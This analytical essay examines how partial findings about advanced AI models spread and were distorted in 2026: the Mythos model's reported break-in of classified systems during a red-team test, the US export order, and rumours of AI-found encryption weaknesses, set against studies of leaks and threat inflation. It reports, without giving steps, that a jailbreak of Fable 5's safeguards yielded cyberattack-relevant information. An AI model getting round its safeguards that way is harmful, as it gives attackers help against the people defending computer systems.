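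Anthropic had released a 245-page document about the model's development, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still found the model "largely shrouded in mystery" in late April, partly because Glasswing's members had released few findings. More users had described their experience by 20 May, when Insurance Journal published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). One unnamed person told the article's reporters that Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models from a less detailed prompt. This advantage would matter most to a beginner. Anthony Grieco, chief security officer of the network equipment maker Cisco, valued the model's speed in scanning code and its help in weeding out false alarms, which would matter most to an expert.

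The most useful check on the drafts was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026), published on 11 June, which reviewed the public evidence. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Chauvin and colleagues assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them, and they found a large and real jump in writing exploits. It put Mythos Preview well past GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the trend, so at the earlier pace a model this good would have arrived around November.

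It was unclear how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen sharply along with the number of flaws recorded through Glasswing. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing the model. An older model with the same budget would have found some of the same flaws. Measuring what Mythos added would require spending the same amount to search the same code with its predecessor.

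The exposed draft was therefore roughly right about exploits, although the lead was a matter of months. Its prediction that attackers would outpace defenders was still unresolved in June. The early exposure probably did little to distort the debate, because a much fuller account followed within two weeks and was largely consistent with the draft.

### The senator's sentence

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 for vetted partners only and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, for everyone else. Two days later Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.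 He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who runs the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks.

This was a second-hand account, like Senator Fulbright's in 1969, and Rudd's own words are not public. The hearing was open, and its official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute. None worked for the NSA or Anthropic, so none was in a good position to explain what the test had involved.

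Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks. In that version, he used the break-in as an example and praised Anthropic, thanking God that the tool had come from that company. He also warned against relying on voluntary tests when the next chief executive might be less ethical.

On 14 June The Economist quoted Warner accurately in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), an article about new American restrictions on Anthropic's models. The magazine used the quotation to show that AI is a more powerful technology than encryption. It made clear that Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him but did not mention a test, so a reader could easily picture a real intrusion.

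The quotation attracted little notice for several days. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts that social media users recast it as "NSA confirms a breach" over the weekend of 20 and 21 June. The NSA had confirmed nothing, and the quotation was a senator's recollection of an authorised test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* made a smaller change in its headline by specifying the NSA's systems. Warner had said "our classified systems", which might mean the NSA's or the whole government's.

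Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, responded on X on 21 June. He wrote that the sentence should not be read literally, that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he had been wrong to leave out caveats. This was candid, but words such as "surely" suggest that he was inferring the test conditions, not reporting what somebody had told him.

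He later posted a firmer account, saying a US official had told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). On 23 June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

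These corrections are weaker evidence than they seem. Each comes from an anonymous official, the two may be the same person, and the government had an obvious reason to play down weaknesses in its secret networks. As reported, neither official denied that Mythos had eventually broken in. The one who spoke to the Associated Press confirmed that Mythos found flaws quickly, but left open how long it took to exploit them, or whether it managed to at all. Chauvin and colleagues had found that Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, so a break-in is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that one happened on these systems.

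TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* lost the distinction again. Its headline was careful, but the article, which drew on the Associated Press report, introduced Warner as another witness to Mythos's ability to break into protected systems quickly.

### What is known about the test

The version of Mythos the testers used has to be inferred. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mythos 5 came out only two days before Warner spoke, so unless the agency received it early, the testers probably used Mythos Preview.

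| Test condition | What officials or reporters have said | What the public does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Anthropic worked with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing | Which agencies took part, and who did what |
| Date | Before 11 June, and probably after Glasswing began in April | The date and length of the test |
| Model | "Mythos" | The version, and whether any safeguards were on |
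| Target | "Our classified systems" (Warner), "internal networks" (Defense One) or highly sensitive government systems (Associated Press) | Which systems, how many, and whether they were live |
| Help for the model | Joshi assumed that it worked alongside other tools | Its starting access, its tools and the part humans played |
| Defences | Nothing | Whether anyone was watching for the attack or trying to stop it |
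| Result | Mythos found certain flaws within hours | The number and seriousness of the flaws, and whether Mythos exploited them |

The model's starting access matters most. Classified networks are usually cut off from the public internet, so somebody probably had to place Mythos inside or give it a connection, which is a large part of an attacker's work. In that case, the result would show how far an intruder could spread once inside, which is worrying enough, but not much about whether an outsider could get in. "Almost all" is also hard to interpret without a total, since it could mean nine systems out of ten or several hundred.

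Some of the people correcting the viral claim filled these gaps with their own guesses. The blog Virtual Uncle argued that the "credible reading" was that the test used replicas of the classified networks. Neither official is reported to have said so, and Straight Arrow described the NSA as probing its own networks. Virtual Uncle also referred to "the Rudd testimony", though Rudd had not testified at the hearing, and credited Warner with a comparison between AI and encryption that closely matches one made by The Economist.

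There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A foreign intelligence service would gain much more from learning which systems had flaws and how Mythos found them than from learning which version the NSA tested, in which month, or whether "broke into" accurately described what Mythos did.

### Did the finding lead to the order on foreign access?

On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, even an employee in the United States. Anthropic said the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg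 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company shut both off for all customers to be sure of complying.

A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. Outsiders therefore had to piece together the reasons from Anthropic's statement and anonymous sources.

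Once the Warner quotation spread, it looked like the missing explanation. Tom's Hardware presented it as shedding more light on the ban. Virtual Uncle went further and argued that the government was really worried about the model's hacking ability, which Anthropic could not remove without ruining the product, and had never been worried about a fault in the safeguards, which Anthropic could fix.

Public alarm over "NSA confirms" cannot have caused the order, which came out more than a week earlier. The finding itself could still have prompted it, because Rudd knew of the finding before Warner spoke, and other officials may have too.

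The scope of the order is better evidence against the theory. The Economist reported that America's allies still had Mythos Preview after the order. If that was the model in the NSA's test, the government let allies keep it while restricting its successors. The order also reduced the NSA's own access. Defense One reported that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, and Joshi's official said that its red teams could no longer use Mythos. A government alarmed by flaws in its own networks would presumably want its testers to keep looking for them, though it may not have intended to cut them off.

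Reporters traced the government's action to a different trigger, a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. While testing Fable 5 in the week of its release, Amazon's researchers discovered a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and obtained information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem on a call with the government that was already scheduled. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he told the Treasury secretary. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, also listed concern about unauthorised Chinese access and general fears about cybersecurity as reported reasons.

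Amazon's finding was disclosed only in part. The company would not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic, and said only that governments often ask its advice and that it keeps those discussions private. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. Both statements appear in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report published by Arab News. More than 100 security specialists then asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away would hurt defenders. Many of the signatories regularly used rival models for the same work, so they could compare them, but their letter was also advocacy.

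Jassy's warning is still the best-supported immediate cause. Several news organisations reported it, and it fits the timing, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Anthropic also said the government had raised a potential security issue, which sounds more like a reported bypass than a general worry about powerful models.

The warning does not fully explain the order, because the bypass affected Fable 5 but the order also covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. Officials who knew about the NSA test may have taken Amazon's report more seriously, because a bypass of Fable's safeguards matters only if the model behind them is dangerous. If so, the NSA finding influenced the order, but no official has been quoted as saying that. The Economist raised the possibility that the government simply wanted to punish Anthropic. An independent arbiter might have helped, but the administration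 had recently told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its reports.

### The Five Eyes warning

On Monday 22 June, a day after Joshi's first correction, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about AI and cybersecurity. In Defense One's paraphrase, the most advanced AI models could sharply change the threat within months, not years, by helping both attackers and defenders move faster. The shorter summary under the article's headline mentioned attackers and defenders but left out the timescale, the most urgent part of the warning.

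The alliance's warning forecast what AI models in general might do, while Warner's "not in weeks, but in hours" described the result of one test. Both appeared in the same Defense One article, which paraphrased the warning, so a hurried reader could take one as support for the other. A forecast of faster attacks would be reasonable whether or not Mythos had broken into anything at the NSA. The five governments also could not all examine the newest version for themselves, because the American order had made no exception for the other four, and Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies locked out of Mythos 5.

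## What was said about AI-found encryption weaknesses before the official statements?

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an American AI company had broken the encryption that protects online banking. Unlike the debate over Mythos, which started from a leaked draft and a senator's recollection, the rumour started from hearsay, and for several days nobody could point to a document or a test. Anthropic was about to release encryption papers that had no practical effect, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in encryption now in use. These findings were all unpublished, and much of the confusion came from mistaking the two sets for one.

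### RSA, elliptic curves and lattices

Secure websites, banking apps and software updates rely on public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which stays secret. It is easy to calculate the public key from the private key, but no one has publicly shown a way to do the reverse in a practical amount of time.

RSA encryption relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. Anyone can multiply the prime numbers 61 and 53 to get 3,233, but finding those primes from 3,233 takes some searching. In RSA-2048, the version in the rumour, the public number has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Somebody who found its two prime factors could read protected traffic and forge signatures. In September, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor an RSA number of 896 binary digits. The work took about ten days, used thousands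 of chips and produced no faster factoring method, according to *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a very large whole number. A computer makes the public key by adding a standard starting point to itself that many times, using shortcuts to do this quickly. Nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public key. The keys are much shorter than RSA's, often 256 bits. Bitcoin uses this method for the signatures that authorise payments.

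A large enough quantum computer could break both methods. No such machine exists yet, but governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods that should resist such an attack. The leading methods use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. In a simplified version, the private key is a list of secret numbers and the public key is a set of sums made from them, each slightly wrong. If the sums were exact, school algebra would recover the secret numbers, but the small errors prevent this. NIST has standardised two such systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on shared keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys short but might give an attacker something to exploit.

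### The rumours, 25 to 29 November

AI models had been solving famous mathematical problems all autumn, so a break in encryption seemed plausible. According to Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026), Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work at OpenAI, mentioned on his blog on 24 November that he had heard rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers.

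The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he was "virtually certain", from multiple reliable sources, that AI labs had one or more unpublished "bombshells" in code-breaking. He added that he was much less confident about what they were, and that the details might have been garbled in retelling. Just before this, he had predicted that AI would find algorithms that break encryption in current use. A hasty reader could combine the two claims and conclude that such a break already existed. The newsletter thezvi, which later compiled a timeline of the episode, attributes much of the early talk to this kind of misreading.

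Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard more specific accounts of three possible breaks, one each in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a structured-lattice problem), according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'*. On 26 November, the journal Nature published a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026).

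Over the weekend of 28 and 29 November, social media users settled on the claim that a leading American lab had cracked RSA-2048, though no lab had said so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes an unrelated paper of 23 November on using AI to make a future quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, which may be part of the reason the rumor named RSA-2048.

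Several small events that Sunday made the claim look more credible. An Anthropic employee linked to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), where well-known cryptographers promised a statement. An organiser of a workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Both were real signs that Anthropic had a result in cryptography, but neither concerned RSA. Then Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, wrote that he had "heard this" about RSA from a few people, though they may all have been repeating the same rumour. Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim.

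The most informative leak came from Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed. On Sunday he posted a hash of a paper's title, which would let him prove later that he had known the title without revealing it now. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone can guess a title, hash it and check whether the strings match. Adding random characters to the title before hashing it would have made guessing hopeless, but Hoskinson had not done this. By Monday morning Michael DeBono had found the title by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible guesses.

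The title of the unpublished paper did more to correct the rumour than anything the companies had said. It contained the words "quantum" and "lattices", so experts could tell that the paper was not about RSA. Steven Murdoch, a professor at University College London, made this point to Reuters on Monday.

Similar rumours had circulated before. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a possible breakthrough, which some staff linked to a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. An unsigned document then circulated online, claiming that OpenAI's system had broken a standard cipher. Nobody produced evidence for that claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not deny the project and called the story an "unfortunate leak". The episode gave people good reason to doubt the rumours of 2026, but this time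 the companies had found weaknesses.

### The lattice papers and the review group, 30 November

Anthropic published four papers at about six on Monday evening. Hours earlier, two House Democrats had asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

The main paper presented a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. If each component of the lattice has size n and the number of components is fixed, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This is slower growth than earlier methods have, so the new algorithm is faster on large enough lattices, but it needs an enormous amount of computation at realistic sizes. Similarly, a flat price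 of a million pounds is lower than a price that starts at one pound and doubles at every step, but only after about 20 steps.

CIRG wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which came out the same evening, that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the two standards. (The observable universe contains roughly 2 to the power of 266 atoms.) The standards also gain strength by adding components while keeping n at 256, which avoids the speed-up. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems and that it had tried and failed to extend them into a practical attack. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer for the security company Trail of Bits, agreed that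 the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

Experts differed more about the future. Earlier that day, going by the title and what he had heard, Aaronson (2026) had written in *Now It Can Be Told* that some leading post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He meant that the problems they rely on no longer looked hard, in theory, for a quantum computer. He too saw no imminent danger, but pointed out that later researchers often make a new algorithm more efficient. The review group also expected improvements soon, and thought the open question was whether they would make the actual standards any easier to break. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

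CIRG has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity and mostly work at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Bochum. The group set out to advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience. Anthropic had sent the lattice results to several of the members on 16 November, and the group formed about twelve days later, when the rumours were already spreading. Its first public act probably fed them. For a day, its website showed only a list of eminent names and a promise of a statement, so readers had to guess why the group had formed.

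The review group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort than the new attack requires. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations to continue, MeriTalk reported. The review group suggested combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one failure would not expose everything. It also asked AI labs to report which systems they had tried to break, which attempts had failed, and how hard they had tried.

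The group's members could read the proofs, so their view of the algorithm is strong evidence. At least one of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, had helped design both standards, which gave him expertise as well as a stake in the verdict. The group could only pass on Anthropic's reassurance that the company had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. More importantly, the group assessed only the lattice papers and had not examined any new attack on RSA or elliptic curves, so its calm verdict could not settle whether the rest of the rumours were true.

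### Two government statements, 2 December

On Wednesday the US government issued two statements. In the first, the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which carry military, intelligence and classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

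The NSA issued the second statement jointly with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting the country's computer infrastructure. They too wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption. But in consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

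Both statements can be true. The three agencies ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so a narrow threat now or a broad one in five years would fit their wording. They were also discussing AI alone, while the NSA had included quantum computers. And the NSA was addressing people whose secrets stay sensitive for longer. The name of an intelligence source might still get somebody killed in 2036, while a card payment from 2026 will be of little use to a thief by then. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

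The two statements were compatible, but neither gave the likelihood or confidence level that US analysts must include in an intelligence assessment. A bank's security chief therefore could not tell from them whether the agencies expected a practical attack in one year or in ten.

The agencies also did not say which discoveries they meant, and many people assumed they meant Monday's papers. Polymarket, a betting site, posted that the NSA had acted "following Anthropic's recent cryptographic discoveries". Freedom Bunker reproduced the post in *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) but thought the NSA's action and the discoveries were unrelated. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited the Anthropic research as an example of the advances behind the warning. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security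 Systems* noted only that the warning had followed the papers, which was true but encouraged readers to draw the same conclusion.

Two details suggested that the lattice attack had not prompted the NSA's warning. The NSA had referred to several companies, while the lattice papers came from one. It also still recommended moving to the lattice standards, as Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds*. If the lattice attack had caused the alarm, the NSA would have been sending everyone towards the weakness. That day a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

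The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had weakened these methods, although readers were tempted to look for a broken algorithm among them. It did not approve any of them for national security systems in the first place. It accepted a larger version of RSA, with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change.

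### What the companies confirmed, 2 to 5 December

Late on Wednesday, the internet company Cloudflare published a joint statement in which large technology companies backed the government's call to change encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, counted eight of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) described the discoveries as "undisclosed" in its headline. On Thursday, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This encouraged guesses that elliptic curves were the weak point, but the move to post-quantum encryption would have replaced P-256 anyway. Musk issued a warning early on Thursday and wrote on Friday that there was "no immediate risk".

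On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", and that they had promptly told the government. They added that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms.

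| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| First official word | 30 November, from Anthropic | 2 December, from US agencies |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some encryption in current use, but not the post-quantum standards |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |
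| Practical effect | None at the key sizes people use | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies, but the size of the weakness is secret |
| Who can check | Anyone who can follow the proofs | The companies and the US government |

The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", so the statement was an authorised disclosure that both sides had shaped. The best evidence in it that the weaknesses are serious is that the companies are changing their own encryption, at their own expense, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and finishing critical systems sooner. Federal agencies, by comparison, have until the end of 2030 to start using post-quantum keys even on their most important systems.

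Aaronson's original remark holds up well, since the labs did have unpublished results in code-breaking and he was right to doubt the details. Outsiders cannot tell whether his sources meant the lattice papers, the other weaknesses or both, because the companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. His separate prediction that AI will break encryption in current use is still unresolved.

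### The fall in Bitcoin

Freedom Bunker reported that Bitcoin slid on the rumour before the lattice papers came out. By 30 November it was falling towards $50,000. A Wisevoter headline that day linked the fall to weakness in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index. On 5 December Caputo and colleagues wrote that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had "plunged" in recent days while shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. They gave no figure for the fall in cryptocurrencies.

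The rise in cybersecurity shares suggests that investors were worried about encryption, since a general fall in technology stocks would normally have pulled those shares down too. It is weaker evidence that the rumour moved prices, because anyone who sold Bitcoin after 2 December could have been responding to two official statements about weaknesses in current encryption, and to guidance against methods that some cryptocurrencies use. Only the fall before Monday evening could be an effect of rumour alone, and the Nasdaq was weak then as well. The RSA story also should not have mattered much to Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves for its signatures, though investors may not have known this or may have feared that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. A better test would compare hourly prices of Bitcoin and technology shares around the weekend's posts and the official statements.

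### Should the companies have said more, or said it sooner?

Naming the weak algorithms would tell attackers where to look. It is already public knowledge that AI models can find such weaknesses, which is what Bostrom called an idea hazard. Researchers who find a flaw in a program can usually tell its maker first and the public once a fix is ready, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Most defenders would also gain little from knowing the names, because the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithms are weak.

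That last argument is weaker for an organisation that cannot replace everything at once. A hospital with RSA in one system and elliptic curves in another would want to know which to change first. Keeping the attack method secret also protects much more than withholding the algorithm's name, which may protect less than it appears to because only a few public-key algorithms are in wide use and a rich government could examine all of them.

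The companies expect others to make similar discoveries, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from doing so. The argument was relevant because the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times. If Goldwasser is right, withholding the details gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how quickly they use it.

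Most of the complaints were about the lattice papers. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released them once the rumours started, since they posed no imminent threat. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the two weeks of secrecy a "failed attempt at 'responsible disclosure'" that had caused needless panic. Knodel blamed the audience and wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure "instead of engaging in breathless commentary". In thezvi's view, critics were blaming Anthropic for other people's coverage and had wrongly assumed that because these papers were harmless, nothing else was going on.

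Two weeks is a short time for outsiders to check a difficult proof, and Anthropic could not be sure in advance that nobody would turn the proof into a practical attack. But by the weekend of the rumours, Anthropic could safely have announced that the forthcoming papers were about lattices, and that their results required a quantum computer and did not threaten systems in use. This would have answered the speculation about the hashed title and the renamed session.

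A denial would not have ended the RSA rumour, because Anthropic had another finding to protect. If the company had denied a break in RSA on 29 November, people would have asked about elliptic curves next, and a refusal to answer would have looked like confirmation. On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, falsely claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers could efficiently do whatever quantum computers can, which would have made RSA breakable. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. Each such denial makes a company's silence about the next rumour more revealing.

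The agencies had an easier way to reduce the confusion, which was to state publicly on Wednesday that their warning was not about the lattice papers. There was little security reason to leave this out, since an official told the Wall Street Journal so that day and the companies published it on Saturday.

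## Who releases partial findings, and how do they frame them?

Nearly everyone who spoke about the encryption weaknesses, including the companies, the NSA and cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, had a reason to sound alarmed or calm. Scholars have studied such motives mostly in American intelligence, especially in the debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their theories fit AI findings fairly well, although private companies now release much of the material.

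### Why would a government tolerate leaks?

American law sets harsh penalties for leaking, but in the 96 years to 2013 prosecutors brought only about a dozen cases over leaks to the press. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and hard to prosecute without revealing more secrets. Pozen (2013) argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* that senior officials also benefit from leaving most leaks unpunished.

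Pozen's argument starts with the "plant", an authorised disclosure that the White House makes anonymously through a reporter. A plant lets officials defend a secret programme without formally acknowledging it. In his example, unnamed officials told reporters that the Yemeni government had consented to the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen. If the White House approved this disclosure, it reassured Americans about the strikes without officially breaking any promise of silence to Yemen. But planting works only while readers can't be sure who is behind an anonymous story. If prosecutors pursued every unauthorised leak, people would soon work out that the unpunished disclosures were official.

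Many disclosures fall between a plant and a leak, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For instance, a cabinet secretary's aide may have general permission to talk to reporters but not have cleared a particular remark with anyone.

Pozen's best evidence concerns discipline inside agencies. Agencies can reprimand or fire someone without a trial, so if trials were the main obstacle to punishing leakers, agencies would use these penalties often. Pozen asked the State, Treasury and Energy departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for records of penalties against suspected media leakers, and they found none.

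Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that officials leave damaging leaks unpunished by choice. Experienced observers can often identify a planted leak by asking whom it helps, so tolerating other leaks does little to disguise the planted ones. In his view, officials hold back because a crackdown would provoke a political backlash from the press and civil-liberties groups, and because leakers could turn to publishers abroad. Fear of an outcry could also explain the missing penalties that Pozen found. For anyone reading an anonymous story, asking who benefits will often reveal the source if Sagar is right, but will only narrow the possibilities if Pozen is.

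### How do officials shape a finding before its release?

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicisation as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he explained that politicians who want to win a public argument push for firmer estimates because hedged ones are of little use to them. Some bully analysts, while others keep asking the same question until the analysts realise which answer would be welcome.

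Rovner's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives American and British examples. The 2002 American estimate put Iraq's chemical weapons at 100 to 500 tons, though no earlier estimate had gone above 100. The new upper figure was based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. One of Tony Blair's communications staff suggested issuing the British government's dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which would make it "more interesting to the media".

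Publication then made the errors harder to correct, because reconsidering a published judgment would have meant admitting a mistake in public. Rovner thinks this is partly why neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered their judgments when UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived weapons programme. Politicisation can also make a danger sound smaller. In *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, Rovner warned of a "soft" form in which intelligence officials tone down bad news to keep their access to leaders.

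Robert Jervis, who wrote a book on intelligence failures, at first held a similar view of Iraq but abandoned it. In a 2010 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that analysts had reached most of their conclusions before the political pressure mounted. Foreign services had reached similar conclusions, he added, even in countries that opposed the war. The CIA had also refused to endorse the administration's claims of a link between Iraq and terrorism. Jervis asked why anyone should assume that analysts gave in to pressure about weapons if they could resist it about terrorism. The journalist Thomas Powers replied that several foreign services had not agreed, and that Germany had warned the CIA about a key source on biological weapons.

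Jervis's point about terrorism is strong evidence that analysts believed much of what they wrote about weapons, but it is a weaker defense of the public versions. He accepted that top officials' statements had gone beyond the intelligence, and an honest mistake about Iraq's weapons can't explain why the public white paper had fewer caveats than the secret estimate.

### Why did the public accept the exaggeration?

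Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asks why open debate failed to correct the claims about Iraq. He counts a claim as threat inflation if it passes any of four tests:

- It goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- It belongs to a pattern of worst-case claims about matters that have little to do with each other.
- It rests on a double standard, with weak evidence accepted when it is alarming and rejected when it is reassuring.
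- It is circular, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from its weapons.

In Kaufmann's account, the White House had two main advantages. First, it controlled which intelligence became public. When it published part of the October 2002 estimate, it withheld 40 caveats and dissents, including the State Department's on the aluminium tubes. Second, it changed the terms of the debate over Iraq. Americans had argued for years about whether they could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought they could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam Hussein might attack the United States directly. The old majority split because its members had not yet formed settled views on that question.

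The political scientist Ronald Krebs thought Kaufmann had overrated the president's power. In a reply that Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) quotes at length, he argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led Americans to focus on what was possible rather than what was probable, so opponents of the war had no winning argument, however good their facts. The blog's Daniel Nexon largely agreed but saw a danger of circular reasoning, since the opposition's failure does not prove that it had to fail. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both executive power and public fear as explanations.

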